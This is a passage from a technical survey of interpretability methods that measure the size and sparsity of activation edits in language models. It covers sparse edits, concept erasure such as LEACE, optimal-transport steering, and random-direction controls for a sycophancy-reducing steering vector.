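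Both papers score descriptions of activations, but no published work seems to score edits this way. The adaptation looks fairly easy, since an edit's score could count the choice of features, their new strengths, and a share of the dictionary. This would distinguish choosing the features once from choosing them again for every sentence. Makelov and colleagues' greedy search chooses them again each time, so over a thousand sentences its score would include a thousand choices, compared with one for a fixed edit.

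### Learning sparse edits

Instead of searching a dictionary, a researcher can make sparsity part of what an optimiser aims for. An early example comes from Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*. Their edit multiplies activations by learned numbers. At each chosen layer, token and site, the activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h\,(1 + \beta\alpha),$$

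where $\alpha$ is the learned number for that location and $\beta$ is a switch. With $\beta = 1$ the edit should favour the correct answer, and with $\beta = -1$ the wrong one. Write $c$ and $w$ for the logits of the correct and wrong answers, $p$ for the model's probabilities over all tokens, and a plus or minus for the setting of the switch. Training then maximises $E + \lambda_F F + \lambda_M M$, averaged over prompts, with

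$$E = -\max(0,\, w^+ - c^+ + m) - \max(0,\, c^- - w^- + m)$$

$$F = -D_{KL}(p^+ \,\|\, p) - D_{KL}(p^- \,\|\, p), \qquad M = -\sum |\alpha|$$

$E$ measures effectiveness and reaches its maximum of zero when the favoured answer leads by at least the margin $m$ in both settings. $F$ measures what the paper calls faithfulness, which is how well other tokens keep their probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Because it covers all tokens, it also penalizes the intended swap between the two answers, so $E$ and $F$ conflict even when an edit changes nothing else.

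$M$ is the minimality term. Counting the nonzero $\alpha$ would give an optimiser no gradient, so Stoehr and colleagues penalise the sum of absolute values, which tends to push small values to zero. This penalises size as well as number, so two scalars of 0.5 add as much to the penalty as one scalar of 1. For the final evaluation, they count the parameters with an absolute value of at least 0.01.

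They compared this scaling method with steering vectors, which add a free vector at every location and were trained on the same objective. They tested both methods on GPT-2 small, using the name sentences and prompts that state a false fact, such as that the capital of Germany is Paris, and then ask for the capital. After training with many settings of $\lambda_F$, $\lambda_M$ and $m$, they took two pairs of measures and kept, for each pair, the runs that no other run beat on both. Each method supplied about half of the runs kept for effectiveness and faithfulness, but scaling supplied about 85% of those kept for effectiveness and minimality. The steering vectors did better on the training prompts but lost much of their advantage on new ones.

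The minimality result depends heavily on what is counted. In GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers, a 19-token prompt and 1,600 numbers per activation, scaling has 912 parameters and steering has 1,459,200. But one scalar changes all 1,600 numbers in its activation, and $\alpha = -1$ deletes the activation when the switch is on. If all the parameters are in use, both methods change the same 1,459,200 numbers. The parameter count better measures how much the researcher had to specify, and scaling has a real advantage on that measure because it can only strengthen, weaken or reverse the activation already present at a location. The threshold of 0.01 is less fair, because it means one percent of the activation for a scalar but an absolute amount for an entry of a steering vector.

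In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (July 2026), Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues counted the neurons an edit changes. They wanted a model to perform a task, such as translating an English word into French, without seeing any examples in the prompt. For each neuron, they computed the difference between its average activation when the prompt included ten worked examples and when it included none. They multiplied this difference by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects the right answer, and started with the $n$ highest-scoring neurons. An optimiser then repeatedly revised which neurons to change and by how much, never changing more than $n$ at a time. The repetition matters because neurons interact, and some of the highest-scoring ones lowered the right answer's logit when the researchers changed them alone.

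The table gives average accuracy on the six tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt.

| Edit | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 3 (8B) | Gemma 3 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| function vector, best layer | 0.57 | 0.33 | not applicable |
| 64 neurons, no repeated revision | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 64 neurons, full method | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 2,560 to 4,096 neurons, full method | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

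A function vector is a steering vector built by averaging the outputs of a few important attention heads. Editing 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of those available, worked much better than using a function vector and nearly as well as editing thousands. On many tasks, 4 to 32 neurons were enough. Spreading the neurons over several layers helped a lot for the smallest sets, while sets of 64 or more could work within a single layer. Some of the advantage over function vectors probably comes from the optimiser rather than from sparsity, since it shrinks considerably without the repeated revision.

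The edit looks less tiny when measured in bits. Qwen 3 (8B) has 147,456 of these neurons, so specifying which 64 to edit takes about 800 bits, and setting their strengths at 7 bits each takes about 450 more. That is far less than the 28,672 bits for a full vector of 4,096 numbers at the same precision, but it still leaves an optimiser room to find an edit that works for reasons unrelated to how the model performs the task. Requiring the edit to work on new prompts limits this.

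The choice of neuron is a bigger worry. Ernst and colleagues edit the outputs of attention heads just before the model projects them into the residual stream. A head doesn't treat the coordinates of its output separately, so the count of 64 depends on the basis that training happened to produce, as it would in the residual stream. A good control would be to randomly rotate each head's output coordinates and run the search again. If 64 coordinates still sufficed, the low count would reflect the power of the search rather than anything special about those neurons.

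The same method also steered open-ended writing towards 500 concepts in each of two Gemma 2 models. With 64 neurons, it matched older dense steering methods on a combined score for concept presence, fluency and instruction following. In the larger model, Ernst and colleagues examined successful 256-neuron edits for 150 concepts and found 81 neurons that recurred in more than 80% of the edits. So up to a third of the neurons in a typical edit had little to do with the particular concept, and the number of neurons edited overstates how many distinguish one concept from another.

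### Five features that do nothing

A low edit count is only useful if the researcher picks from the right features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) edits five SAE features to change whether a model continues a sentence with "is" or "are". The edit copies the features' strengths from a donor sentence whose subject differs in number. A control copies the same features' strengths from a sentence where only another noun changed number. An edit succeeds if the donor's values flip the verb and the control's values don't.

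They first ranked all features by how much removing each one worsens the model's predictions on ordinary text, then greedily picked five of the top 50. This succeeded 0% of the time on GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, no better than five features picked from a random set.

The dictionaries caused only part of the problem. In many language models, a few coordinates take very large values at certain tokens, so most of the variation in the activations lies along one direction. SAEs reconstruct this direction from a group of features whose components in other directions cancel out. Removing one of these features upsets the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so they take up many of the top places in the ranking. They also differ between training runs. In five of the models, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run. Delisle and Tan tried two repairs.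 One keeps the dictionary but leaves out of the ranking any features aligned with the dominant direction, and the other trains a new SAE on activations with that direction removed.

| Model | Original ranking | Filtered ranking | New SAE | Filtered, double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% | 49.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% | 72.9% |
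| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 78.7% |

The filtered ranking uses the same features as the original, so for three models the 0% result came from the shortlist, not the SAE. The number of features edited hardly mattered. On GPT-2, the filtered edit succeeded 8.7% of the time with one feature and 9.0% with five, but doubling the size of the change raised the success rate to 49.4%.

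Pythia-160M remained at zero after both repairs. The researchers edited only the final token in this model but every token in the others, so editing "five features" meant far fewer changes in Pythia-160M. In a separate test, they replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and then edited every token in all models. Pythia-160M then reached 15.6% with the filtered ranking and 17.6% with the new SAE, but stayed at 0.02% with the original ranking. The improvement may come from editing more tokens or from the reconstruction, which discards anything the SAE didn't capture, including traces of the original subject's number.

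### How circuit research counts

Researchers who look for circuits face the same problem with a different unit. A circuit is the subset of a model's components that performs a task, and the usual test keeps those components and replaces the outputs of the rest with averages. A smaller circuit therefore means a larger edit. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name sentences uses 26 heads, which make up 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. With the rest replaced, the logit difference between the names was still 87% of the full model's.

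To check that the circuit $C$ contained nothing superfluous, they required that every component $v$ make a difference in at least one setting. Writing $F$ for the average logit difference, there has to be some set $K$ of other components for which

$$\left|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\right|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads in the model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A backup head therefore looks useless until one disables the heads it backs up. All the components passed, but the bar was low: the weakest contributed about 1% of the original logit difference.

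This criterion also depends on the choice of unit. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a toy model in which one component does the whole task and two others always output +1 and −1, which cancel. Removing either of the two ruins the answer, so all three components pass as necessary, even though the first works alone. If we treat the cancelling pair as a single component, removing it changes nothing, and the same circuit fails the criterion. The SAE features that rebuild the dominant direction behave much like this pair. Testing groups of components as well as single ones would catch the problem, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of components.

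The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB*, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, avoids choosing one circuit size. A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, or a ranking of components from which to build them. Let $f(s)$ be the performance of the circuit that keeps a fraction $s$ of the model, scaled so that the full model scores 1. The benchmark computes two areas:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(s)\,ds, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(s)|\,ds$$

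A high CPR means that the circuits perform the task well, and a low CMD means that they reproduce the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. GPT-2 small has heads that make the correct name less likely, so a circuit without them could outperform the full model. This would raise both numbers, improving the CPR score but worsening the CMD score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition on the benchmark.

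Edits could be scored the same way, by plotting success against how much of the model is changed and taking the area under the curve. The score would then depend heavily on the scale of the horizontal axis. On a linear axis from none of the model to all of it, edits to less than 1% of the model cover only a hundredth of the range, and a 64-neuron edit falls well within that. A logarithmic axis would give small edits more influence, but its starting point would be another arbitrary choice.

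## Measuring how far an edit moves an activation

Counting the units an edit changes does not measure how far each unit moves, and in Delisle and Tan's experiment on GPT-2, that distance mattered more than the count. The size of an edit is the distance between the activation before the edit, $h$, and the activation after it, $h'$. Researchers measure this distance in several ways, and which of two edits is larger can depend on the measure.

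### Four distances

The simplest measure is the Euclidean norm $\|h'-h\|$, the square root of the summed squared changes. A norm of 5 is large for an activation of length 10 and tiny for one of length 500, so researchers often divide by the activation's own length:

$$\rho = \frac{\|h'-h\|}{\|h\|}$$

Another option is to divide by the natural difference, the distance between the activations on two matched sentences that differ only in the attribute of interest. Full replacement then has a size of exactly 1. The Mahalanobis distance instead takes account of how much activations vary on ordinary inputs:

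$$\sqrt{(h'-h)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h'-h)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of ordinary activations. If the axes vary independently, the formula divides the change on each axis by that axis's standard deviation.

For example, an activation might have two numbers, each averaging zero, with natural variances of 100 and 1. The original sentence gives $(10, 0)$ and the matched sentence gives $(10, 2)$.

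| Measure | Edit $(5,0)$ | Edit $(0,5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | 5 | 5 |
| relative to the activation, $\rho$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| relative to the natural difference | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| scaled by natural variance | 0.5 | 5 |

Only the last measure distinguishes the two edits. The first edit leaves the activation at an ordinary value, while the second leaves it five standard deviations from the average, where the network may never operate on real text. All four measures count what an edit adds as well as what it removes, unlike the removed weight in Makelov and colleagues' test.

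Each measure can be misleading. The very large coordinates that Delisle and Tan describe inflate $\|h\|$, which makes $\rho$ small even when an edit removes a lot. If one coordinate is 1,000 and the rest of the activation has length 50, deleting everything except that coordinate gives a $\rho$ of only 0.05. The natural difference depends on which matched sentence is chosen, and a sentence that differs in more ways usually makes the same edit look smaller.

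Scaling by variance requires an estimate of $\Sigma$, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for an activation of 4,096 numbers. An edit along a direction that never varies on ordinary text should have infinite size, but $\Sigma$ has no inverse when such directions exist, and the usual substitute, the pseudo-inverse, gives the edit a size of zero. This error is especially serious if the measure is meant to detect edits that act through hidden pathways.

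Researchers also use variance to judge steering vectors before adding them. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) proposes that steering is more reliable when the difference between two classes' average activations is large compared with the variation within each class.

### Steering strength and degraded text

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, steered seven models with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters from one output language to another. At each layer he found a direction $d$ that separated the two languages, measured the average distance $\Delta$ between them along it, and made the edit

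$$h' = h + \alpha \Delta d.$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ therefore measures the edit in multiples of the natural difference between English and Chinese along this axis. At $\alpha = 1$, the edit moves the average English activation to the same point on the axis as the average Chinese one. This was sometimes enough to change the output language. In Qwen 3.5-2B, $\alpha = 1$ at layer 20 switched Spanish output entirely to Chinese. In the same model, steering towards English with $\alpha = 2$ at layer 18 cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 0.3%.

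The same $\alpha$ gave very different values of $\rho$ across layers and models, because $\rho = |\alpha\Delta|/\|h\|$ also depends on how far apart the languages are and how long the activation is. Coefficients are no easier to compare in the more common method, which scales the steering vector to length one. With that method, $\alpha = 10$ gives a $\rho$ of 0.2 if the activation has length 50, but 0.02 if it has length 500. Srivastav therefore matched $\rho$ rather than $\alpha$ when he compared his direction with a standard steering vector built from average differences. At the same $\rho$, his direction switched English to Chinese 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the standard vector.

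Many effective edits had a modest $\rho$, while larger values more often came with repetitive or otherwise degraded text. The layer also mattered. In all 20 combinations of model and direction that he tested at every layer, strong enough steering eventually broke the output, typically starting about three quarters of the way through the network.

Checking only the language of the responses would not reveal this damage. On 200 multiple-choice science questions, unsteered Qwen 3.5-2B answered 92% correctly. Moderate steering produced Chinese reasoning in 98% of the responses, and 80.5% of the answers were correct. Strong steering produced Chinese in every response but no valid answers.

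### The smallest edit that changes a readout

If large edits do damage, a natural response is to look for the smallest edit that achieves the desired change. The simplest case is a linear readout $w \cdot h$, such as a probe's score for "the subject is plural". Suppose the score is $a$ and a researcher wants it to be $b$. Any edit $\delta$ that achieves this satisfies $w \cdot \delta = b - a$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that $|w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|\,\|\delta\|$, so

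$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{|b-a|}{\|w\|},$$

and the two sides are equal only if $\delta$ lies along $w$. The least-norm edit is therefore

$$\delta^* = \frac{(b-a)\,w}{\|w\|^2}.$$

With $w = (3,4)$ and a desired increase of 10, the shortest edit is $(1.2, 1.6)$, which has length 2. Changing only the second number would take an edit of length 2.5. The shortest edit changes two numbers although changing one would be enough, and in a real activation it typically changes thousands. A researcher therefore can't minimise both the length of an edit and how many numbers it changes.

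The answer also depends on the measure of distance. The edit with the smallest variance-scaled size is

$$\delta = \frac{(b-a)\,\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w}.$$

With natural variances of 100 and 1, this edit is about $(3.28, 0.04)$. It is longer than the least-norm edit, but its scaled size is 0.33 instead of 1.60 because nearly all of the change is on the axis with the larger variance. If $w$ is the least-squares readout for a yes-or-no attribute, $\Sigma w$ points along the difference between the two classes' average activations, so the edit with the smallest scaled size is an ordinary steering vector.

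*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) instead fixes the edit's norm and maximises a linear effect, using only edits built from a chosen set of dictionary features. This limits both the size of the edit and the number of features it uses. The best edit is then approximately the effect's direction projected onto the space those features span.

### Erasing an attribute

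To test whether a model relies on an attribute, researchers can remove it from the activations and see how much worse the model gets. The result means little if the removal also destroys other information. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the smallest edit that removes an attribute in one precise sense: afterwards, no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a classifier that ignores the activation. They proved that this holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the attribute, or equivalently when the activation $X$ has zero covariance with the label $Z$. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) solves

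$$\min_{P,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|PX + b - X\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(PX+b,\, Z) = 0.$$

The solution is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\, \Pi\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. $\Pi$ projects them onto the rescaled directions that correlate with the label, and $W^+$ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no attribute whose class averages differ by $c$, the formula simplifies to

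$$r(x) = x - \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mathbb{E}[X])}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}\; c.$$

So the edit always moves the activation along $c$, and a linear readout determines how far.

Among edits of the form $Px+b$ that remove the covariance between $X$ and $Z$, LEACE makes the change with the smallest average squared size. This holds for the Euclidean norm, the Mahalanobis distance and every other norm that comes from an inner product, so the choice among them doesn't matter here as it did for a single readout. The reason is easiest to see for a yes-or-no attribute. The change $r(X)-X$ can be split into a part proportional to the best linear prediction of $Z$ and a part uncorrelated with that prediction. The need to cancel the covariance determines the first part. The second part contributes nothing to the erasure and can only increase the average squared size in any of these norms, so LEACE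 sets it to zero.

Earlier methods used orthogonal projection, which removes the activation's entire component along $c$. If two independent axes again have variances of 100 and 1, and the class averages differ along $(1,1)$, orthogonal projection moves activations by an average squared distance of 50.5, compared with 1.98 for LEACE. Most of the variation along $(1,1)$ comes from the first axis and has little to do with the attribute. The distance LEACE moves an activation depends mainly on its position on the second axis, where the classes are easier to tell apart.

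The size of the edit changed the conclusion in an experiment on BERT, an older Google language model. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from one layer at a time. They compared LEACE with an earlier method, iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the directions it uses. After 20 rounds, the earlier method had deleted 360 dimensions, and classifiers could still partly predict the part of speech. LEACE deleted only 17 dimensions. The larger edit affected BERT's predictions most at layer 6 and the smaller one at layer 11, so a researcher relying on the larger edit would have concluded that BERT uses part-of-speech information at a much earlier layer than it does.

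They also erased part of speech at every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with spectral attribute removal, a similar method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features. They concluded that spectral attribute removal damages more unrelated information. LEACE probably disrupted other computations too in Pythia 12B, where it raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20. Predicting each token from its overall frequency, without any context, gives a loss of 2.66, and losing only grammatical information shouldn't make a model worse than that.

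The smallest edit that satisfies a constraint can still be very large. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) describes a case in which the attribute to erase is an entire second vector. Every direction of the original vector has some covariance with the second, and LEACE must remove even weak covariance, so it must delete the whole original vector.

Linear erasure is also incomplete. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that nonlinear predictors may still recover the attribute, and that even a linear score can remain informative when judged by how well it ranks pairs of examples. The paper describes a later method, SPLINCE, which also requires the edit to preserve the covariance between the activation and the label of a task the researcher cares about.

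### Moving activations from one class to another

Erasing toxicity would leave a model less able to tell toxic text from harmless text, which could even make its output worse. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, therefore looked for the smallest affine edit that moves the activations of one class until their average matches that of another. With class averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the answer is

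$$h' = h + (\mu_2 - \mu_1).$$

The average squared length of a set of changes is never less than the squared length of their average, and the two are equal when every activation moves by the same vector. So ordinary steering with the difference in averages is the smallest edit that meets this constraint when $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 3$, the edit is three times as long as necessary.

Matching averages leaves the spread of the activations unchanged. Singh and colleagues derived a second edit that also matches the covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$:

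$$h' = \mu_2 + \Sigma_1^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\,\Sigma_2\,\Sigma_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_1^{-1/2}\,(h - \mu_1)$$

In one dimension, this shifts the average and multiplies each activation's distance from it by the ratio of the standard deviations. If both classes are normally distributed, it is also the optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into the other with the least total squared movement.

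Matching the covariances as well as the averages can't make the smallest edit any smaller, but it reduced toxicity more. In a test on GPT-2 large, Singh and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and averaged the toxicity of the worst one across prompts. The score fell from 0.39 to 0.33 when they matched only the averages and to 0.29 when they also matched the covariances. The text also became somewhat less fluent. Perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the first edit and to 30.7 with the second.

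*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to replacing one concept with another. It showed that the common way of removing a concept, subtracting the activation's projection onto the steering vector, is the same as LEACE only if the activations have an average of zero and vary equally in every direction. In general, this subtraction moves activations further than necessary.

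To swap two concepts, they then required the edit to reverse the covariance with the label instead of setting it to zero. The smallest such edit subtracts twice what LEACE subtracts. In an image generator it turned horses into motorcycles, but also motorcycles into horses. *MidSteer*'s own method only requires the source concept's covariance after the edit to equal the target's covariance before it:

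$$\mathrm{Cov}(r(X), Z_1) = \mathrm{Cov}(X, Z_2)$$

This edit turned horses into motorcycles about as well as the two-way swap did. On motorcycle prompts, an automatic score for how well pictures matched the word "motorcycle" stayed at 70.7, whereas the swap reduced it to 53.3. Both edits are the smallest possible for their own constraint, so a minimal edit can still be the wrong one if the researcher chose the wrong constraint.

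### Small edits along sensitive directions

The least-norm edit also resembles an adversarial perturbation, which is a more basic reason to doubt that smaller is better. An adversarial perturbation is a tiny change to an input, often invisible to a person, that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. A standard way to construct one is to follow the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest. The smallest activation edit that flips the answer follows the gradient of the logit difference, because for small changes the logit difference behaves like a linear readout whose $w$ is that gradient. The derivation doesn't involve names, plurals or any other concept, and an equally small edit might exist for an output that corresponds to no concept.

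The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Shi and colleagues conclude from their survey that a component that accounts for little of the variation in activations can have a large effect when edited. Conversely, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that one can lengthen a steering vector by adding components that, to a first approximation, don't affect the logits. Choosing the shortest vector removes these components, but the resulting vector is unique because of the researcher's criterion, not because the model uses it.

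Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They looked for the 15 directions in which the loss, a measure of how unlikely the desired next token is, curves most sharply as a steering vector changes. These directions depend less on the concept than on how later layers amplify changes, which varies from input to input. Ordinary steering vectors had only 1–5% of their squared norm in these directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, removing a component with 2.6% of the squared norm reduced the edit's effect on the next-token probabilities by a factor of three to four. Removing such components also improved the steering in all 25 tests of generated text. In one test of positive sentiment on Mistral, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.97.

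The paper also reports that steering along the sensitive component alone produced the wrong behaviour on 53–100% of inputs. The lower end of that range is weak evidence, since random vectors had rates of 60–86% in most conditions. The improvement after removing the component is better evidence, though only indirect for least-norm edits, because these steering vectors were averages, not optimised to be short. But optimising for the greatest effect per unit of length would probably favour sensitive directions more than averaging does. Knowing which directions vary most on ordinary text wouldn't help to identify the sensitive ones, because Azizi and colleagues found that the two sets overlapped about as little as random ones.

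The best reply to the adversarial objection is to require an edit to work on many inputs. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the logit difference on sentence $i$, and $\bar g$ the average of these gradients. A fixed edit $\delta$ changes the logit difference by about $\bar g \cdot \delta$ on average, so the shortest edit that raises it by $t$ has length $t/\|\bar g\|$. If 100 sentences have equally long gradients that are all perpendicular, $\bar g$ is only a tenth as long as each of them, and the shared edit has to be ten times as long as an edit for one sentence. If the gradients are identical, the shared edit can be as short as an edit for one sentence. A short edit that works on many sentences is therefore evidence that the model responds to that direction consistently.

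This requirement matters somewhat in practice, since the steering vectors that Stoehr and colleagues trained succeeded partly because of the training prompts. Srivastav derived language directions from United Nations documents, and they passed a harder test on a separate collection of sentences.

The new inputs must differ from the old ones in relevant ways. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) notes that the same vector might strengthen one feature in some activations and weaken an opposite feature in others, so its effect can differ on activations other than those used to produce it. Even an edit that works on every input might act through a hidden pathway, because the pathway could respond to the same direction in every sentence.

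## Comparing an edit with other edits of equal strength

Even if a short edit works on many sentences, its effect may depend little on its direction. Disturbing a language model almost anywhere changes what it writes, so part of an edit's effect can come from the disturbance alone. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that, at a high steering strength, a random direction lowered the outcome of interest in an OLMo model by 6.6 percentage points compared with no edit. Adding the tested direction raised the outcome by 17.1 points compared with no edit and by 23.7 points compared with the random direction. Subtracting it lowered the outcome by 24.4 and 17.8 points, respectively. The tested direction therefore looks better at lowering the outcome when compared with no edit, but better at raising it when compared with the random direction.

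Researchers use several comparisons to find out where an edit's effect comes from:

- no edit at all
- a random direction
- a random direction from the dominant activation subspace, the few directions along which ordinary activations vary most
- a direction rebuilt from the same examples after scrambling their labels
- the exact negation of the vector
- a plain prompt that asks the model for the behaviour

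The SAEs with frozen random vectors in Makelov and colleagues' test played a similar role for feature dictionaries.

### Equal length is not equal strength

Researchers often compare vectors of the same length, but two such vectors can disturb a model to very different degrees. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, instead match edits by how much they change the output on prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour. For an edit $h' = h + cv$, they measure

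$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_c(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right],$$

where $x$ is an unrelated prompt, $p$ is the model's prediction without the edit and $p_c$ is its prediction with it.

For small edits, $\kappa$ has a simple form. Take one prompt and expand the log-probability of each possible next token $y$ in powers of $c$:

$$\log p_c(y) \approx \log p(y) + c\, v^\top g_y + \tfrac12 c^2\, v^\top H_y v$$

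Here $g_y$ and $H_y$ are the first and second derivatives of $\log p(y)$ with respect to the activation. The KL divergence is the average of $\log p(y) - \log p_c(y)$, with each token weighted by its probability $p(y)$. The term in $c$ drops out of this average because the probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\sum_y p(y)\, g_y = \sum_y \nabla p(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Differentiating this equation once more shows that the average of $-H_y$ equals the average of $g_y g_y^\top$. This matrix is the Fisher information, $F$. Averaging it over the unrelated prompts gives

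$$\kappa \approx \tfrac12 c^2\, v^\top F v, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[g_y g_y^\top\right].$$

The number $v^\top F v$ is the variance across tokens of the logit changes per unit of push, with each token weighted by its probability. A push that raises every logit equally changes no probabilities, so $v^\top F v$ is zero.

Suppose $v^\top F v$ is 1 for one direction and 100 for another. At $\kappa = 0.1$, the first gets a coefficient of 0.45 and the second gets 0.045. If both had a coefficient of 0.45, the second would use a hundred times the first one's budget, so outperforming the first would mean very little.

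The same substitution shows what an edit can achieve within a budget. If $s$ is the score for the behaviour, then

$$\Delta s \approx c\, v^\top \nabla s = \sqrt{2\kappa}\; \frac{v^\top \nabla s}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}}.$$

With $\kappa$ fixed, a direction does well only if it changes the behaviour a lot relative to how much it changes everything else.

Because the formula holds only for small edits, Luo and colleagues found each coefficient by trying values until $\kappa$ fell between 0.09 and 0.11, without using the behaviour score. Matching edits this way can also push the activation far outside its natural range, because a direction that hardly affects unrelated prompts gets a large coefficient.

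### 960 directions against one steering vector

Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, in the language model Qwen3-14B. They built it by contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages the activation differences between paired examples with opposite answers. At layer 28, the vector raised the logit difference for the non-sycophantic answer by an average of 4.23 over 128 questions. They then tried three kinds of direction at the same $\kappa$, with 320 directions of each kind.

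| Kind of direction | 95th percentile of effects | Directions that beat the vector | Standard deviation of cosine with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.01 |
| from the dominant subspace | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 |
| rebuilt from scrambled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 |

They had fixed a significance threshold of 0.01 in advance. If none of the 320 directions in a comparison has a larger average effect than the vector, its p-value is 1/321, or 0.0093 after correction for three comparisons. If four do, the p-value is 5/321, or 0.016 before correction. The vector's average effect therefore passed the test against random and subspace directions but failed it against scrambled labels, although it beat 316 of those 320.

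Luo and colleagues also required the vector to beat the other directions on the questions where it worked worst. It failed against all three kinds of direction. This is weak evidence against the vector, because they had not established how often a vector with a real effect would pass.

Random directions reached 26.5% of the vector's effect on average. Luo and colleagues also grouped all 960 directions by their cosine with the vector:

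| Cosine with the vector | Effect as a share of the vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Directions with a cosine of 0.3 to the vector have only 9% of their squared length along it, but they achieved 73% of the effect. At face value, this suggests that the exact direction hardly matters.

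The negative cosines suggest that resemblance to the vector isn't all that matters, because opposite cosines don't have opposite effects. Directions unrelated to the vector also raise the score, presumably because any disturbance makes the model less sycophantic on this measure. Taking half the difference between rows with opposite cosines removes whatever doesn't depend on the sign. The remaining effect is roughly proportional to the cosine, at 14% of the vector's effect for a cosine of 0.12, 51% for 0.49 and 89% for about 0.89. More than half of the 73% at a cosine of 0.3 therefore probably comes from the disturbance. This estimate is rough, since the groups mix three kinds of direction that differ in other ways.

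The same calculation needs no grouping when it uses the vector's exact negation. The negation changed the score by −3.90, so about 96% of the vector's effect reverses when its sign is flipped.

### Why scrambled labels leave the direction partly intact

To scramble the labels, Luo and colleagues flip a coin for each pair and swap its two members if the coin lands heads. If $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ is randomly +1 or −1, the rebuilt direction is

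$$v_{\text{scrambled}} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \epsilon_i d_i.$$

One might expect the original direction to cancel out. But every $d_i$ contains some of it, and random signs rarely balance exactly. Let $u$ be the original direction, scaled to length one. The part of the sum along $u$ typically has size $\text{rms}(d_i^\top u)/\sqrt n$, where rms is the root mean square over pairs. The whole sum typically has length $\text{rms}(\|d_i\|)/\sqrt n$. Both shrink at the same rate, so their ratio doesn't depend on the number of pairs:

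$$A = \frac{\text{rms}(d_i^\top u)}{\text{rms}(\|d_i\|)}$$

This ratio approximates the standard deviation of the cosine between scrambled and original directions. For the sycophancy vector, $A$ was 0.61, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.58.

Scrambling shortens the average because the individual differences partly cancel. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of cancellation in ordinary steering vectors, which are short when the individual differences point in different directions. But matching $\kappa$ scales a scrambled vector back up to full strength, including whatever remains of the original direction.

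A quarter of the scrambled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the vector. The four that outperformed it were all very similar to it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. The p-value is still valid if swapping the members of a pair would make no difference without a real effect, but it doesn't test whether the vector outperforms directions unrelated to sycophancy. Luo and colleagues found a similar overlap in 21 combinations of model, layer and example set, all from two related Qwen series, and recommend reporting $A$ alongside the result.

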